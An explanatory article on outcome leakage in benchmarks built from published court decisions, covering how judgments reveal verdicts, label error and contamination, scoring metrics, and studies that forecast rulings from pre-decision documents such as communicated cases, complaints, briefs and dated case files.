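# Outcome leakage in language-model benchmarks built from published legal decisions, and how to separate facts from analysis

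## How a published decision gives away its own result

Legal judgment prediction is the task of working out how a court ruled, or will rule, from a description of the dispute. Researchers have pursued it since at least the 1960s, and it is now a common way to test language models. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* ranks it third among legal use cases, at 17%. Most of the studies in that review reduce the task to classification, where the model picks a verdict from a short list, typically of two.

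A benchmark for predicting legal outcomes is a fixed set of cases with known results, on which researchers can compare models. Courts publish many decisions, so researchers usually take the facts from a decision, hide the result and ask the model to predict it. But judges write decisions to explain results they have already reached, and traces of the result appear throughout the document, including in passages that read like plain narrative. Outcome leakage is information in the model's input that points to the result and exists only because a court decided the case. A model can score well by relying on this information and still be useless for predicting the result of an open dispute.

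### What a decision contains

Šavelka and Ashley (2018), in *Segmenting U.S. Court Decisions into Functional and Issue Specific Parts*, divided 316 American decisions on trade secrets and cyber crime into parts by function. The introduction lists the court, the judges and the parties, and courts fairly often summarise their ruling there. The background gives the procedural history (what has happened in court so far), the relevant facts and the parties' claims. In the analysis, the court works through the issues and states a conclusion on each. Separate opinions by other judges, footnotes and appendices may follow. In the order, which is often near the end, the court upholds or dismisses the claim, allows or refuses the appeal, or sends the case back. The substance of the order is called the disposition. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically identifying eviction cases and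 outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, found that the outcome of Dutch first-instance judgments usually appears within the last 2,500 characters.

UK employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, structure their decisions in a similar way. The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, read the 2013 tribunal rules as requiring reasons that cover the issues, the factual findings, the relevant law and its application. (The Tribunal Procedure Committee and the Lord Chancellor have since remade the rules, with effect from January 2025.) Where the two sides give different accounts, the judge has to choose between them and reports the choice as a finding in the facts section.

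Headings are little help in finding the background of a decision, which is the part a benchmark builder wants. Šavelka and Ashley warn that decisions usually have no explicit sections that match their annotation scheme. When both of them annotated the same 50 decisions, they agreed less about what counted as background (0.774, where 1 is full agreement) than about what counted as analysis (0.935).

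A benchmark item pairs an input with an answer. In Xie, Steffek and colleagues' *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), built from UK employment tribunal decisions, the input is the facts and claims, and the answer is one of four outcome labels: claimant wins, claimant loses, claimant partly wins, or other. Annotators for Östling, Sargeant and colleagues' *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023) produce such labels by marking the passage that contains the result and then coding it, with a separate code for decisions whose outcome they cannot identify. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), which covers Indian cases, uses simpler prompts that give the model the facts and request a 1 if the appellant is likely to win and a 0 if not.

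### One invented case

Suppose that Ms Doyle, a warehouse supervisor, loses her job after stock goes missing. She claims unfair dismissal and unpaid holiday pay. The tribunal rejects the dismissal claim and awards her the holiday pay. Under the four-label scheme the whole case becomes "claimant partly wins"; a benchmark that labels each claim separately would record one loss and one win. These sentences might appear in the decision:

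| Part | Sentence | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "The complaint of unfair dismissal is not well-founded." | The result, explicitly |
| Procedural history | "The parties agreed the holiday-pay figure, so we cancelled the remedy hearing." | A win on holiday pay, implicitly |
| Facts | "The claimant said she had reported a faulty scanner. We did not accept that evidence." | A probable loss, through a finding |
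| Facts | "She failed to establish that anyone else held a key." | A probable loss, through a finding and its tone |
| Facts | "The manager interviewed three colleagues and gave her their statements five days before the disciplinary hearing." | A hint of a loss, through selection |
| Analysis | "Dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses." | The result, to anyone who knows the legal test |
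| Order | "The unfair dismissal claim fails." | The result, explicitly |

Cutting the introduction, the analysis and the order removes every explicit statement of the result but leaves the implicit leakage. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), a study of 33,158 employment tribunal claims, makes the same distinction between language that reveals an outcome directly ("succeeds" and "fails") and language that reveals it indirectly ("not accepted" and "failed to establish").

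The sentence about the three interviews seems to state a legitimate fact, since the employer's own paperwork would record them before any hearing. But the judge's choice to include it leaks information about the outcome. The judge describes the investigation because its fairness decided the case, and may leave out a grievance that Ms Doyle thought central. This leak comes from the selection of facts as a whole, so searching for particular phrases won't find it.

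Procedural passages can be just as revealing in real decisions. The Employment Tribunal opens its decision in *Mrs L Harris Pugh v Net Natives Ltd* (2026) by explaining that the reasons cover liability and "decisions in principle in respect of remedy", and that the final calculations came separately. It describes the claims only after this. That first paragraph implies, without stating it, that the claimant won at least one claim, because tribunals do not normally calculate a remedy for someone who has lost everything.

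### Leakage, label error and contamination

Besides outcome leakage, which is a fault in the question, a benchmark can have label error, where the outcome label in the answer key does not match what the court decided. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues ran a keyword search over the closing part of Dutch eviction judgments and counted a case as an eviction if words such as "eviction" or "leave" appeared. The search mislabelled 103 of the 292 cases in which the court had ordered no eviction. Such errors can arise because a judge who writes that eviction is not necessary still uses the keyword. Appeal decisions can also lead to label error because they report earlier rulings. Šavelka and Ashley's program sometimes mistook the conclusion of a lower court or a party for that of the court deciding the case.

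Training-data contamination arises when the model's training data included the decision, or writing about it, so the model may have memorized who won. Even if Ms Doyle's facts had no flaws and her label were correct, the score would still mean little.

Leakage, label error and contamination need different repairs. Editing the input can reduce leakage, while fixing a label error requires someone to reread the decision. Contamination requires testing on cases the model cannot have seen, or at least checking what it has memorized. Leakage and contamination inflate scores, but label error more often lowers them because correct answers are marked wrong.

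The literature does not consistently distinguish contamination from leakage. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, define contamination as having the same data in the training and evaluation sets. Later they also use "contamination" for a judgment text that contains its own verdict, and add that machine-learning researchers call this data leakage. Watson and colleagues describe published judgments as "potentially contaminated texts", by which they mean leakage, and discuss memorisation as a further threat. Readers of a benchmark paper therefore have to check which problem the writer means by "contamination".

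### Reading the scores

Plain accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 80 of 100 claims fail, a model that always answers "loss" scores 80% without having learned anything.

Macro-F1 shows when a model does well on the common outcome but misses the rare one. For each outcome, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real instances that the model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. In a set of 20 wins and 80 losses, a model that always predicts a loss is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 on losses and 0 on wins, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44. A model that finds 12 of the wins and mistakes 8 of the losses for wins has precision and recall of 0.6 for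 wins and 0.9 for losses. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 84%, but its macro-F1 is 0.75.

Leakage can raise macro-F1 substantially. Suppose the facts of each of the 8 missed wins contain a stray sentence that reveals the result, and the model uses it. The model now finds all 20 wins, and macro-F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.89 because of 8 cases in 100. An observer can't tell from the score alone that leakage caused the increase.

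AUC measures how well a model's predicted probabilities of winning rank the cases. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss. Suppose three wins receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two losses receive 0.5 and 0.2. The model orders five of the six win-loss pairs correctly (it puts the 0.4 win below the 0.5 loss), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike macro-F1, AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "win" and "loss".

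Accuracy also exceeds the weaker class's F1 in real results. The Dutch keyword search had an accuracy of 0.86, but its F1 was 0.90 for evictions and 0.75 for non-evictions, giving a macro-F1 of 0.82. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, correctly predicted 70.2% of US Supreme Court decisions over nearly two centuries. Their F1 was 0.77 when the Court left the earlier ruling in place and 0.57 when it reversed. Their reported average F1 of 0.69 weights the classes by size; the macro-F1 would be 0.67.

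### Identifying, categorising, forecasting

Whether a high score is meaningful depends on the task. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) explain the difference in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*. Identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, for which a keyword search may be enough. Categorisation means sorting documents by outcome, using text from cases the court has already decided. Forecasting means predicting the ruling from text available before it.

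Leakage is not a fault when the task is to identify a decision's outcome rather than forecast it. The purpose of the Dutch eviction project was to collect outcomes for legal research, so its program was supposed to read the end of the judgment. The machine-learning version reached 92% accuracy on test cases. The same accuracy would mean something different for a forecasting system, which has to predict the outcome without reading it.

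Most benchmarks built from published decisions fall into the middle category, categorisation. Mumford and colleagues describe the common practice of stripping references to the outcome from post-decision text as a practical way to simulate forecasting. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* goes further and defends the word "prediction" on the ground that its input deliberately excludes explicit outcome information. That defence is weaker than it looks, because the paper also says that the facts and claims are the judges' summaries of what the parties stated. Watson and colleagues later reused those fact summaries, adding a short description of each claim, and at least one of two annotators marked 289 of 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as leaking the outcome. Excluding explicit results seems to have worked for most claims, but the summaries were still written after the hearing.

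### The verdict in the input, and the facts written to fit it

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 English-language papers, published from 2014 to August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. They counted a paper as real forecasting only if its data would have been available before the judgment, which they determined from the paper's description of its dataset. Twelve papers, about 7%, qualified, and only seven of those used text as input. Three more might have qualified, but their data was private, so outsiders could not check.

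The survey did not rerun the systems, so it may have misclassified papers with careless dataset descriptions, and by its own account it may have missed some papers. A paper fails the survey's test if its test inputs come from the judgment, however little that inflated its score. The 7% is therefore the share of experiments with a suitable design. It does not measure leakage, although models do score much lower on documents that predate the ruling.

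Kapoor and colleagues made the finding more widely known, but they described it differently. In their account, many of the papers use the text of the final judgment to "predict" a verdict which that same text includes. Medvedeva and McBride mainly document a subtler problem. The systems they describe typically receive the facts section, and only "sometimes also the reasoning of the court". They object that even a facts section with no verdict in it is the wrong input, because "that formulation cannot exist until the judgment is made."

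Their reasons come from how litigation works. Each side revises its account to answer the other's, and witnesses change their accounts at the hearing. The court then settles the disputed facts and keeps only those that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. A lawyer advising Ms Doyle before the hearing would have her version and perhaps the employer's, but not the tribunal's view of the scanner.

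Some papers do leave the verdict in the input. Kapoor and colleagues also cite the earlier review by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, which blamed such errors partly on inadequate filtering of verdict information. But the 171-paper survey does not count these cases separately, so it does not show that 93% of the field left the verdict in the input. A benchmark builder who knows only about this kind of leakage may delete the order and the analysis, search for "dismissed", and mistakenly conclude that no leakage remains.

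In 2023 it was less clear how much the subtler fault matters than Medvedeva and McBride's tone suggests. Mumford and colleagues wrote that year that post-decision facts might contain clues to the verdict, "although this has not been proven", and their own experiment found no sign that people can use them. They had 41 final-year students read the facts sections of fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and say whether the court had found a violation. The students were right 51% of the time. Since 60% of the cases they reviewed were violations, answering "violation" every time would have scored higher, and the law students who knew this area best did no better than the computer scientists. This result is a good reason not to assume that every facts section makes the outcome obvious. It is much weaker evidence that the sections contain no clues, because the students saw at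 most eight solved examples, while a classifier can train on thousands and pick up patterns of wording that no reader would notice.

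## Deciding what the benchmark measures and which documents it may use

Before choosing documents, a benchmark builder has to decide what the benchmark should measure. If it measures forecasting, it may use only documents from before the ruling. If it measures rule application, the model receives facts that a court has already settled and has to reach the court's result by applying the law. These facts may come from the judge's findings, provided that the text neither states nor implies the result.

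The available documents often determine what a benchmark can measure. A builder who has only published judgments cannot make a true forecasting benchmark from them, however carefully she edits them. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* argues more generally that researchers have to understand their legal data to know which task they can perform.

### What each purpose allows

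Ms Doyle, the invented warehouse supervisor, said that she had reported a faulty scanner before the stock went missing. Her case might produce these sentences:

| Source | Sentence | Forecasting | Rule application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her claim form | "I told my manager that the scanner was faulty." | Yes | No, the point is still in dispute |
| The employer's response | "The claimant made no report about a scanner." | Yes, once filed | No, the point is still in dispute |
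| The tribunal's findings | "The claimant did not report a faulty scanner." | No | Yes |
| The tribunal's findings | "She failed to persuade us that she had reported it." | No | Only if reworded as a plain finding |
| The tribunal's analysis | "The employer carried out a reasonable investigation." | No | No, this is part of the legal test |

The third sentence exists only because the tribunal decided the case, and it hurts her claim, so it is leakage in a forecasting benchmark. In a rule-application benchmark it is a legitimate premise, because the model still has to work out its legal effect. The last sentence contains some of the answer. Medvedeva and McBride criticise a system for fair-trial cases for the same reason, because its users must first answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, so the input already includes part of the decision.

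The argument for forecasting depends on who would use the system. Medvedeva and McBride ask builders to name the user and the stage of the proceedings, and then to test only on what that user would have at that stage. Someone considering a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights has her own account and perhaps some judgments from domestic courts, while a law firm preparing for a hearing has its written submissions. They say that, at a minimum, nothing in the test set should derive from the judgments the model has to predict, although they accept that judgments may help to train it. They think the most dependable design is to collect documents from pending cases and wait for the courts to rule, which is slow but guarantees that no model has memorised the result.

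A good score on such a test supports a conclusion like "the model predicts 70% of tribunal rulings correctly from the claim form and the response". It doesn't show that the model knows any law, because the model could do well just by knowing which sorts of claim usually fail.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a trial into two tasks: the judge establishes the facts from the evidence and then applies the law to them. One reason to measure only the second task, rule application, is that a model's errors are easier to interpret when it starts from the settled facts, because it cannot go wrong by misjudging whom the judge would believe. Judge-written facts are also much easier to get than lawyers' briefs. For *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues wanted briefs from American federal courts, but the courts refused to waive their download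 fees and the team had to turn to private databases.

The matching claim is "given the facts as the court stated them, the model reaches the court's result in 70% of cases". The words "as the court stated them" are important because the judge has already picked out the facts that matter. Picking them out is a large part of a lawyer's skill, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

Medvedeva and McBride would see little value in either the claim or the benchmark. They point out that a lawyer who wants to know how a decided case came out can read the judgment, and they know of no research showing that better scores on such benchmarks carry over to real forecasting. This defeats any forecasting claim but is a weaker objection to the narrower claim, since examiners also set questions to which they know the answers. An objection that is harder to answer follows from *Can Predictive Justice Improve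 the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Bex and Prakken, 2021), which argues that if decision predictors tell judges anything useful about an individual case, it is in the explanations and not in the predictions. A benchmark that scores only "win" or "loss" does not assess explanations, so a builder who wants to measure legal reasoning will probably have to grade the reasons too.

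### The Strasbourg comparison

The best-known test of what happens when researchers replace judge-written facts uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against States. For roughly 15–20% of applications, the Court sends the government a document called a communicated case, which contains a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them and questions for the government. The Court publishes these documents before the final decision, often by many years (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *JURI SAYS*).

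In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained and tested three kinds of model twice on the same cases, once using the facts section of the final judgment and once using the communicated case. The models predicted whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which gives weights to words and short phrases. The other two, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, were early language models, tiny by current standards. For each test year, the team trained the models on cases from earlier years. Each cell below gives macro-F1 on judgment facts, then on communicated cases.

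| Test year | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

Medvedeva and McBride later quoted H-BERT's result as 0.92 against 0.64, without saying that these figures come from 2019, the year with the widest gap. From 2016 to 2018 the gap was between 0.16 and 0.18, and in 2020 the order of the two scores reversed. Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether the 2020 cases differed in length, vocabulary or the States involved, found no such differences, and called the year an anomaly. Averaged over all five years, H-BERT's gap is about 0.15, a little over half the 0.28 gap in 2019.

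Communicated cases are also unusually convenient documents for forecasting. The Court writes them in a uniform style, and its questions often show how it characterises the complaint in law. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from other sources to be even harder. But people who have not yet applied have no communicated case, and most applicants never get one. The JURI SAYS website forecasts Strasbourg rulings from these documents. According to COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, an entry in a Brussels research project's survey of legal technologies, the site shows each prediction only once the judgment is out, so it is not quite a public test of forecasting.

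### What the drop in score measures

The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 may not measure the size of the leak, though Medvedeva and colleagues lean toward reading it that way. They considered whether the judgment facts were easier only because they were longer, averaging about 2,000 words against 1,800. So they cut text from the middle of the judgment facts until the lengths roughly matched, and ran the SVM again. Its score barely changed in 2018 (0.78 to 0.77) and rose in 2019 (0.79 to 0.83). They took this to suggest that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts.

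The ruling may well do so, but this test can't show it. Trimming controls for the number of words and not for what the words say. As the same paper acknowledges, a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the State's account and what the Court found when it investigated. A model without that information should do worse even if the judges had written the facts with perfect neutrality. The fall in score therefore mixes two effects:

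score on judgment facts − score on pre-decision text = effect of leakage + effect of missing legitimate information

One measurement can't determine two unknowns. Suppose adding the government's reply to each communicated case would raise H-BERT's 2019 score from 0.64 to 0.78. Leakage could then account for at most half of the 0.28 difference.

The pattern of errors suggests that the missing information matters. On the 2019 communicated cases, the SVM had an F1 of 0.73 for violations and only 0.57 for non-violations. On the judgment facts, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. One would expect this difference if the communicated cases gave only the applicants' side, since a weak complaint is hard to recognise without the other side's answer.

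An American experiment that Medvedeva and colleagues describe gives some idea of how large the second effect can be. Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate complaints about lawyers. The text of the complaints gave a weighted F1 (an average in which common outcomes count for more) of 0.52 at best. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it to 0.55, and adding the allegation codes that intake staff had assigned raised it to 0.70. The codes may already have reflected a view of the merits, but staff assigned them before the outcome, so the improvement didn't depend on information from a final decision.

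To isolate leakage, a researcher has to hold the information constant and change only what gives the result away. Experiments that remove leaking phrases from the same text try to do this. The Strasbourg comparison is still useful for measuring how far a judgment-based score overstates a model's ability to forecast from communicated cases, since that overstatement is the whole drop, whatever caused it.

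### Evidence lists taken from judgments

Newer work by Liu and colleagues replaces the court's facts with the parties' evidence. They started with 1,000 Chinese civil judgments, 100 for each of ten kinds of dispute, such as unpaid wages, house leases and inheritance. Legal experts removed judgments that described the evidence too vaguely, which left 657 first-instance cases. The resulting benchmark, LFPBench, labels each of the plaintiff's claims as fully supported, partially supported or rejected.

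Models predicted the labels from three kinds of input, always with the plaintiff's claims included. The first was the list of evidence. For the second, the model used that list to predict what facts the court would find, and then worked from both the list and its own prediction. The third was the facts that the court did find. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Court-found facts |
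|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67 | 51.47 | 55.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80 | 52.58 | 56.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09 | 48.10 | 49.45 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31 | 40.49 | 40.18 |
| Law-Llama3.1-8B | 31.10 | 30.12 | 33.13 |
| LawJustice-Llama3.1-8B | 35.21 | 28.96 | 32.33 |

These models date from about 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Answering "fully supported" every time would score 38.7%, which beats both of the specialist legal models at the bottom, so differences in their scores are not informative. The four general models averaged 46.72% on evidence and 50.46% on court-found facts. Liu and colleagues report this gap of 3.7 percentage points as a relative decrease of 7.42%. Predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 percentage points of the gap.

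Court-found facts helped the models more when the defendant had submitted no evidence. For the general models, the average gap was 5.9 points in those cases and 2.3 points when the defendant had submitted evidence. For GPT-4o, the gaps were 11.2 and 1.1 points. If court-found facts helped mainly because the judge had settled who was telling the truth, the gap should have been widest where both sides brought evidence. The court's narrative may supply details that a short evidence list lacks, or it may leak more of the outcome in one-sided cases. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

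A more basic problem with treating LFPBench as a forecasting test is that its evidence lists come from the judgments. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the evidence and claims, then reviewed the output by hand. The benchmark therefore fails Medvedeva and McBride's minimum condition and is only a simulation of forecasting. A judge who has already decided may describe the decisive exhibits more fully, which would leak the result into the evidence list and make the gap look too small. But judgments also summarise evidence and drop much of its detail, as Liu and colleagues say, which would lower the evidence score and make the gap look too large. It is therefore hard to say which way the benchmark errs.

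In one of its side experiments, the order of the parties' evidence changed Claude 3.5's predictions. In cases with evidence from both sides, plaintiffs lost outright 17.2% of the time. The model predicted an outright loss in 18.4% of these cases when the defendant's evidence came last, but in 1.8% when the plaintiff's came last. A builder who plans to give a model both parties' documents should try both orders before trusting a score.

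### Complaints and briefs

A complaint, the document that opens an American lawsuit, avoids the problem of extracting facts from a judgment, because the plaintiff's lawyer writes it before the court has done anything. For *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many with the same grievance. They kept the plaintiff's factual claims and allegations, left out the background on the parties, and tested whether models could predict if the plaintiff's side would win or lose.

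The best model reached 66.8%, compared with 50.8% for always guessing the more common outcome. Models that read only the allegations did slightly better than models that read the first 2,048 tokens (word pieces) of the facts and allegations together. The team also gave 200 complaints to legal experts from their own company and final-year law students, who got 53% right overall and 60% when they felt confident. A model got 63% right on the same complaints.

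Part of the difficulty is that a complaint contains no defence, and a competent lawyer can make a weak claim look respectable. The labels contribute at least as much to the difficulty. Semo and colleagues count a settlement as a win and an uncontested dismissal as a loss, and these make up 49% and 42% of the cases. Only about 7% carry the label for a court granting the defendant's motion to dismiss. Most of the labels therefore don't record how a court ruled, and legal expertise may be of limited help in predicting which companies will pay to end a case. The experiments also used cross-validation, which rotates the test set through the whole collection, with no split by date, so a model could train on cases from 2021 and be tested on one from 2013.

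Briefs can supply the missing side. Tippett and colleagues used plaintiffs' and defendants' briefs from 444 federal employment cases to predict rulings on summary judgment, where a court decides without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. Medvedeva and McBride list this study among those whose documents typically present one party's claims, which is accurate for each brief but less fair to a collection that includes both sides. They report the study's score as a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

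Citations to earlier cases were the best predictor of the result, and little of what the models learned from the briefs concerned the facts. Briefs that cited the same precedents as other briefs tended to win, while those with unusual citations tended to lose. The strongest model grouped briefs by shared citations and predicted each brief's result from the results of its neighbours. Tippett and colleagues conclude that good legal research wins motions, but it may equally be that strong cases have more standard precedents to cite. Under either explanation, the method is sound for forecasting but does not test whether a model can apply rules to facts.

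For appeals, the benchmark could also use the lower court's decision. A judge wrote it before the appeal ruling, and it normally reflects both sides. Medvedeva and McBride cite a study of German tax appeals that used such decisions and reached an F1 of only 0.57. They also warn that losing parties don't always appeal, so the cases that reach the higher court are a selected group.

### Keeping later information out of a case file

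With a dated case file, a researcher can reconstruct what anyone could have read on a given day. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with a total of 835,190 filings and orders. A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document and summarised it. A second model, built from many small decision trees, then estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It made a new forecast each time a usable document was filed.

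The team used three rules to keep later information out. First, they removed the filing that recorded how the case ended and everything filed on or after that date. Second, because the model also uses the outcomes of similar cases and the track records of judges and law firms, they drew these only from cases resolved before the present one began. Otherwise, a judge's record could include the ruling in the present case. Third, they split the collection by date, training on the earliest 80% of cases and testing on the latest 20%, with all the documents of a case on the same side.

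The benchmark includes earlier rulings in the same case because a litigator would know about them and take them into account, for example when a court has already granted part of a motion for summary judgment. Whether a document leaks the outcome depends on what the model is asked to predict. An order refusing to dismiss a claim is background if the model must predict how the case will end, but it gives away the answer if the model must predict the ruling on the motion to dismiss.

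The first rule depends on a language model correctly identifying the document that ended a case. If the model misses that document, later filings that mention the result can remain in the input. Lera and colleagues also dropped cases with no recorded ending and cases whose closing documents disagreed about the outcome, although a lawyer can't know on the first day of a lawsuit whether her case will be one of these.

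The model predicted the outcome correctly for 61% of roughly 140,000 test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement", and its macro-F1 was 0.58. Each document is counted separately, so a long case weighs more than a short one. When the model gave a win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and the figure for losses was 95%, but only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. These scores are not comparable with those from Strasbourg or China because the courts, outcomes and models were all different.

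Larger case files helped less than one might expect. A version of the model given only basic information, such as the type of case and the stage it had reached, was already right 58% of the time. Among cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew. Some of what a judgment adds, such as how a witness came across at the hearing, may never appear in the public file.

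Many disputes produce documents but never reach a ruling, so a forecasting benchmark has to define what counts as an outcome as well as which documents serve as input. Lera and colleagues treat settlement as a separate outcome, but they can identify it only when the record mentions it. Many parties settle privately and then drop the case, and the study counts those cases as losses for the plaintiff. The same ambiguity could reverse labels in ClassActionPrediction, which counts a settlement in the record as a win but an uncontested dismissal as a loss, even if a settlement led to it.

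## Selecting decisions and cutting them into facts, analysis and result

Anyone building a benchmark from published judgments has to choose suitable decisions and then extract the facts from each one. The choice matters as much as the cutting because some decisions deal only with what happens after one side has won, and no cut can hide the result in those.

### Decisions written after the result

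*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Stanford University, is mostly about how people judge creative work. An appendix describes this problem in the team's own corpus of American legal outcomes, which covers twelve domains, including workplace discrimination, disability benefits, trademarks and patents. The first version held about 91,000 cases, and a model trained on the text reached an AUC of about 0.82. Verdicts and awards had slipped into the extracted facts, and the corpus included many unsuitable opinions. In each part of the corpus, 17–22% of the opinions came after the disposition and dealt with petitions for lawyers' fees, motions to overturn a verdict or reopen a judgment, and settlements. Usually only the winner can ask the other side for fees, so the facts in a fee petition usually reveal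 who won.

The team's filter probably made outcome leakage worse. The team wanted rulings on the merits (on who is right, rather than on procedure), but its filter favoured opinions containing words that announce a disposition, which are the ones that state their results most openly.

The team rebuilt the dataset from about 1.16 million opinions of federal district courts. In each of three areas, they searched for the statute behind the claims and for signs of the procedural posture, meaning the stage and type of ruling. They kept rulings on the merits, discarded rulings from later stages and removed duplicates, which left 54,147, 42,935 and 11,419 opinions in the three areas. In one of these areas, a model trained on the text reached an AUC of 0.78. The difference from 0.82 doesn't isolate the effect of the selection faults, because the team also changed the extraction.

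The stage of a ruling also affects how much the judge's tone reveals about the outcome. When Spangher and colleagues predicted outcomes from the framing of the facts alone, they got AUCs of 0.72 and 0.66 on trial opinions in two areas, but only 0.57 and 0.54 on motions to dismiss. Summary judgment fell between the two in one area (0.60) and slightly below motions to dismiss in the other (0.53). They attribute the difference to authorship, since the judge writes her own findings after a trial, while the facts on a motion to dismiss come from the plaintiff's complaint. A benchmark builder can therefore reduce leakage without editing the text by choosing early rulings, but the benchmark then tests predictions of whether a claim survives, not who finally wins.

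Posture can also serve as a shortcut, since some types of ruling favour one side. Predicting from posture alone gave an AUC of about 0.61. The team then included equal numbers of wins and losses within each posture, which lowered the AUC to 0.48 and 0.47, about the level of guessing. They also dropped plaintiffs without lawyers, who in one area made up 17.5% of cases and won 3.9% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Posture and the lack of a lawyer are not outcome leakage, because both can be known before the ruling. Removing these signals makes the benchmark a better test of reasoning from facts, but less representative of the cases courts see.

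### Short decisions and excluded outcomes

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* uses a much simpler filter, page count. Of the 52,339 employment tribunal decisions in the original collection, 32,853 had only one page. Many of these record that a claimant withdrew or that an employer never responded, and contain almost no facts. The dataset keeps 19,090 longer decisions. The prediction task excludes 4,508 of these because GPT-4 found no substantial facts or claims in them, so page count is only a rough guide to content. The Stanford team also discarded very short documents, after its extractor invented facts for court forms that contained none.

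A judgment's length is a poor guide to the stage of the case it covers. A tribunal can hold separate hearings on liability, remedy and costs, and write a judgment after each. A ten-page judgment on how much compensation Ms Doyle should receive would pass the page filter even though it is the tribunal's equivalent of a fee petition.

The page filter can also remove properly contested cases. A tribunal may give its reasons orally and write them down only if a party asks within 14 days (Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek, 2024, *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*). A full hearing can therefore produce a one-page judgment.

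Whether procedural rulings belong in a benchmark depends on who will use it. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues distinguish "procedural predictability", which covers everything that can happen to a claim, from "substantive predictability", which leaves out cases decided on procedure. Someone studying whether workers can enforce their rights would keep withdrawn and late claims and count them as losses. A lawyer who expects to meet every deadline would rather exclude them. Strike-outs, where the tribunal throws out all or part of a claim, are harder to classify because some concern the merits, as when a claim has no reasonable prospect of success, and others only that the claimant stopped pursuing it. The builder needs to know the reason for each strike-out and can't find it just by searching for the term.

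Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) selected decisions for *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* by outcome. They kept 85,268 of the 141,607 appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court whose outcomes they could identify. They excluded appeals that the court found inadmissible or wrote off as redundant, for example after a settlement, because the facts section doesn't describe the formal reasons for such rulings. They also excluded appeals in which the court partly approved and partly dismissed the main request.

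These exclusions suit a rule-application benchmark better than a forecasting one, because the scores apply only to the 60% of appeals that turned out to be admissible and got a clear answer.

### Cutting at the headings

The easiest way to separate facts from analysis is to use the court's own section breaks. A typical Swiss judgment has four parts: an introduction naming the judges and parties, the facts, the "considerations" (the legal reasoning) and the ruling. Because this layout is so regular, Niklaus and colleagues could process the judgments with HTML parsers and regular expressions (search patterns for text).

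Such patterns need separate work for each language and still miss cases. The team could not extract a ruling from 5% of the French decisions and 0.2% of the German ones. Among the decisions with a ruling, they could not identify the outcome type in 12% of the German ones and 0.1% of the French ones. If the failures are mostly unusual decisions, the benchmark will contain too few of them.

Researchers have also kept different parts of the decisions. According to Niklaus and colleagues, Aletras and colleagues (2016) used the court's considerations as input in their study of Strasbourg cases. Long and colleagues (2019) gave their model the fact descriptions, the plaintiffs' pleas and the relevant articles of law for 100,000 Chinese divorce proceedings. Şulea and colleagues (2017) used the entire case description from French Supreme Court decisions. They attributed their very high scores to the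 court's predictability, but Niklaus and colleagues see a strong possibility that the input revealed the labels.

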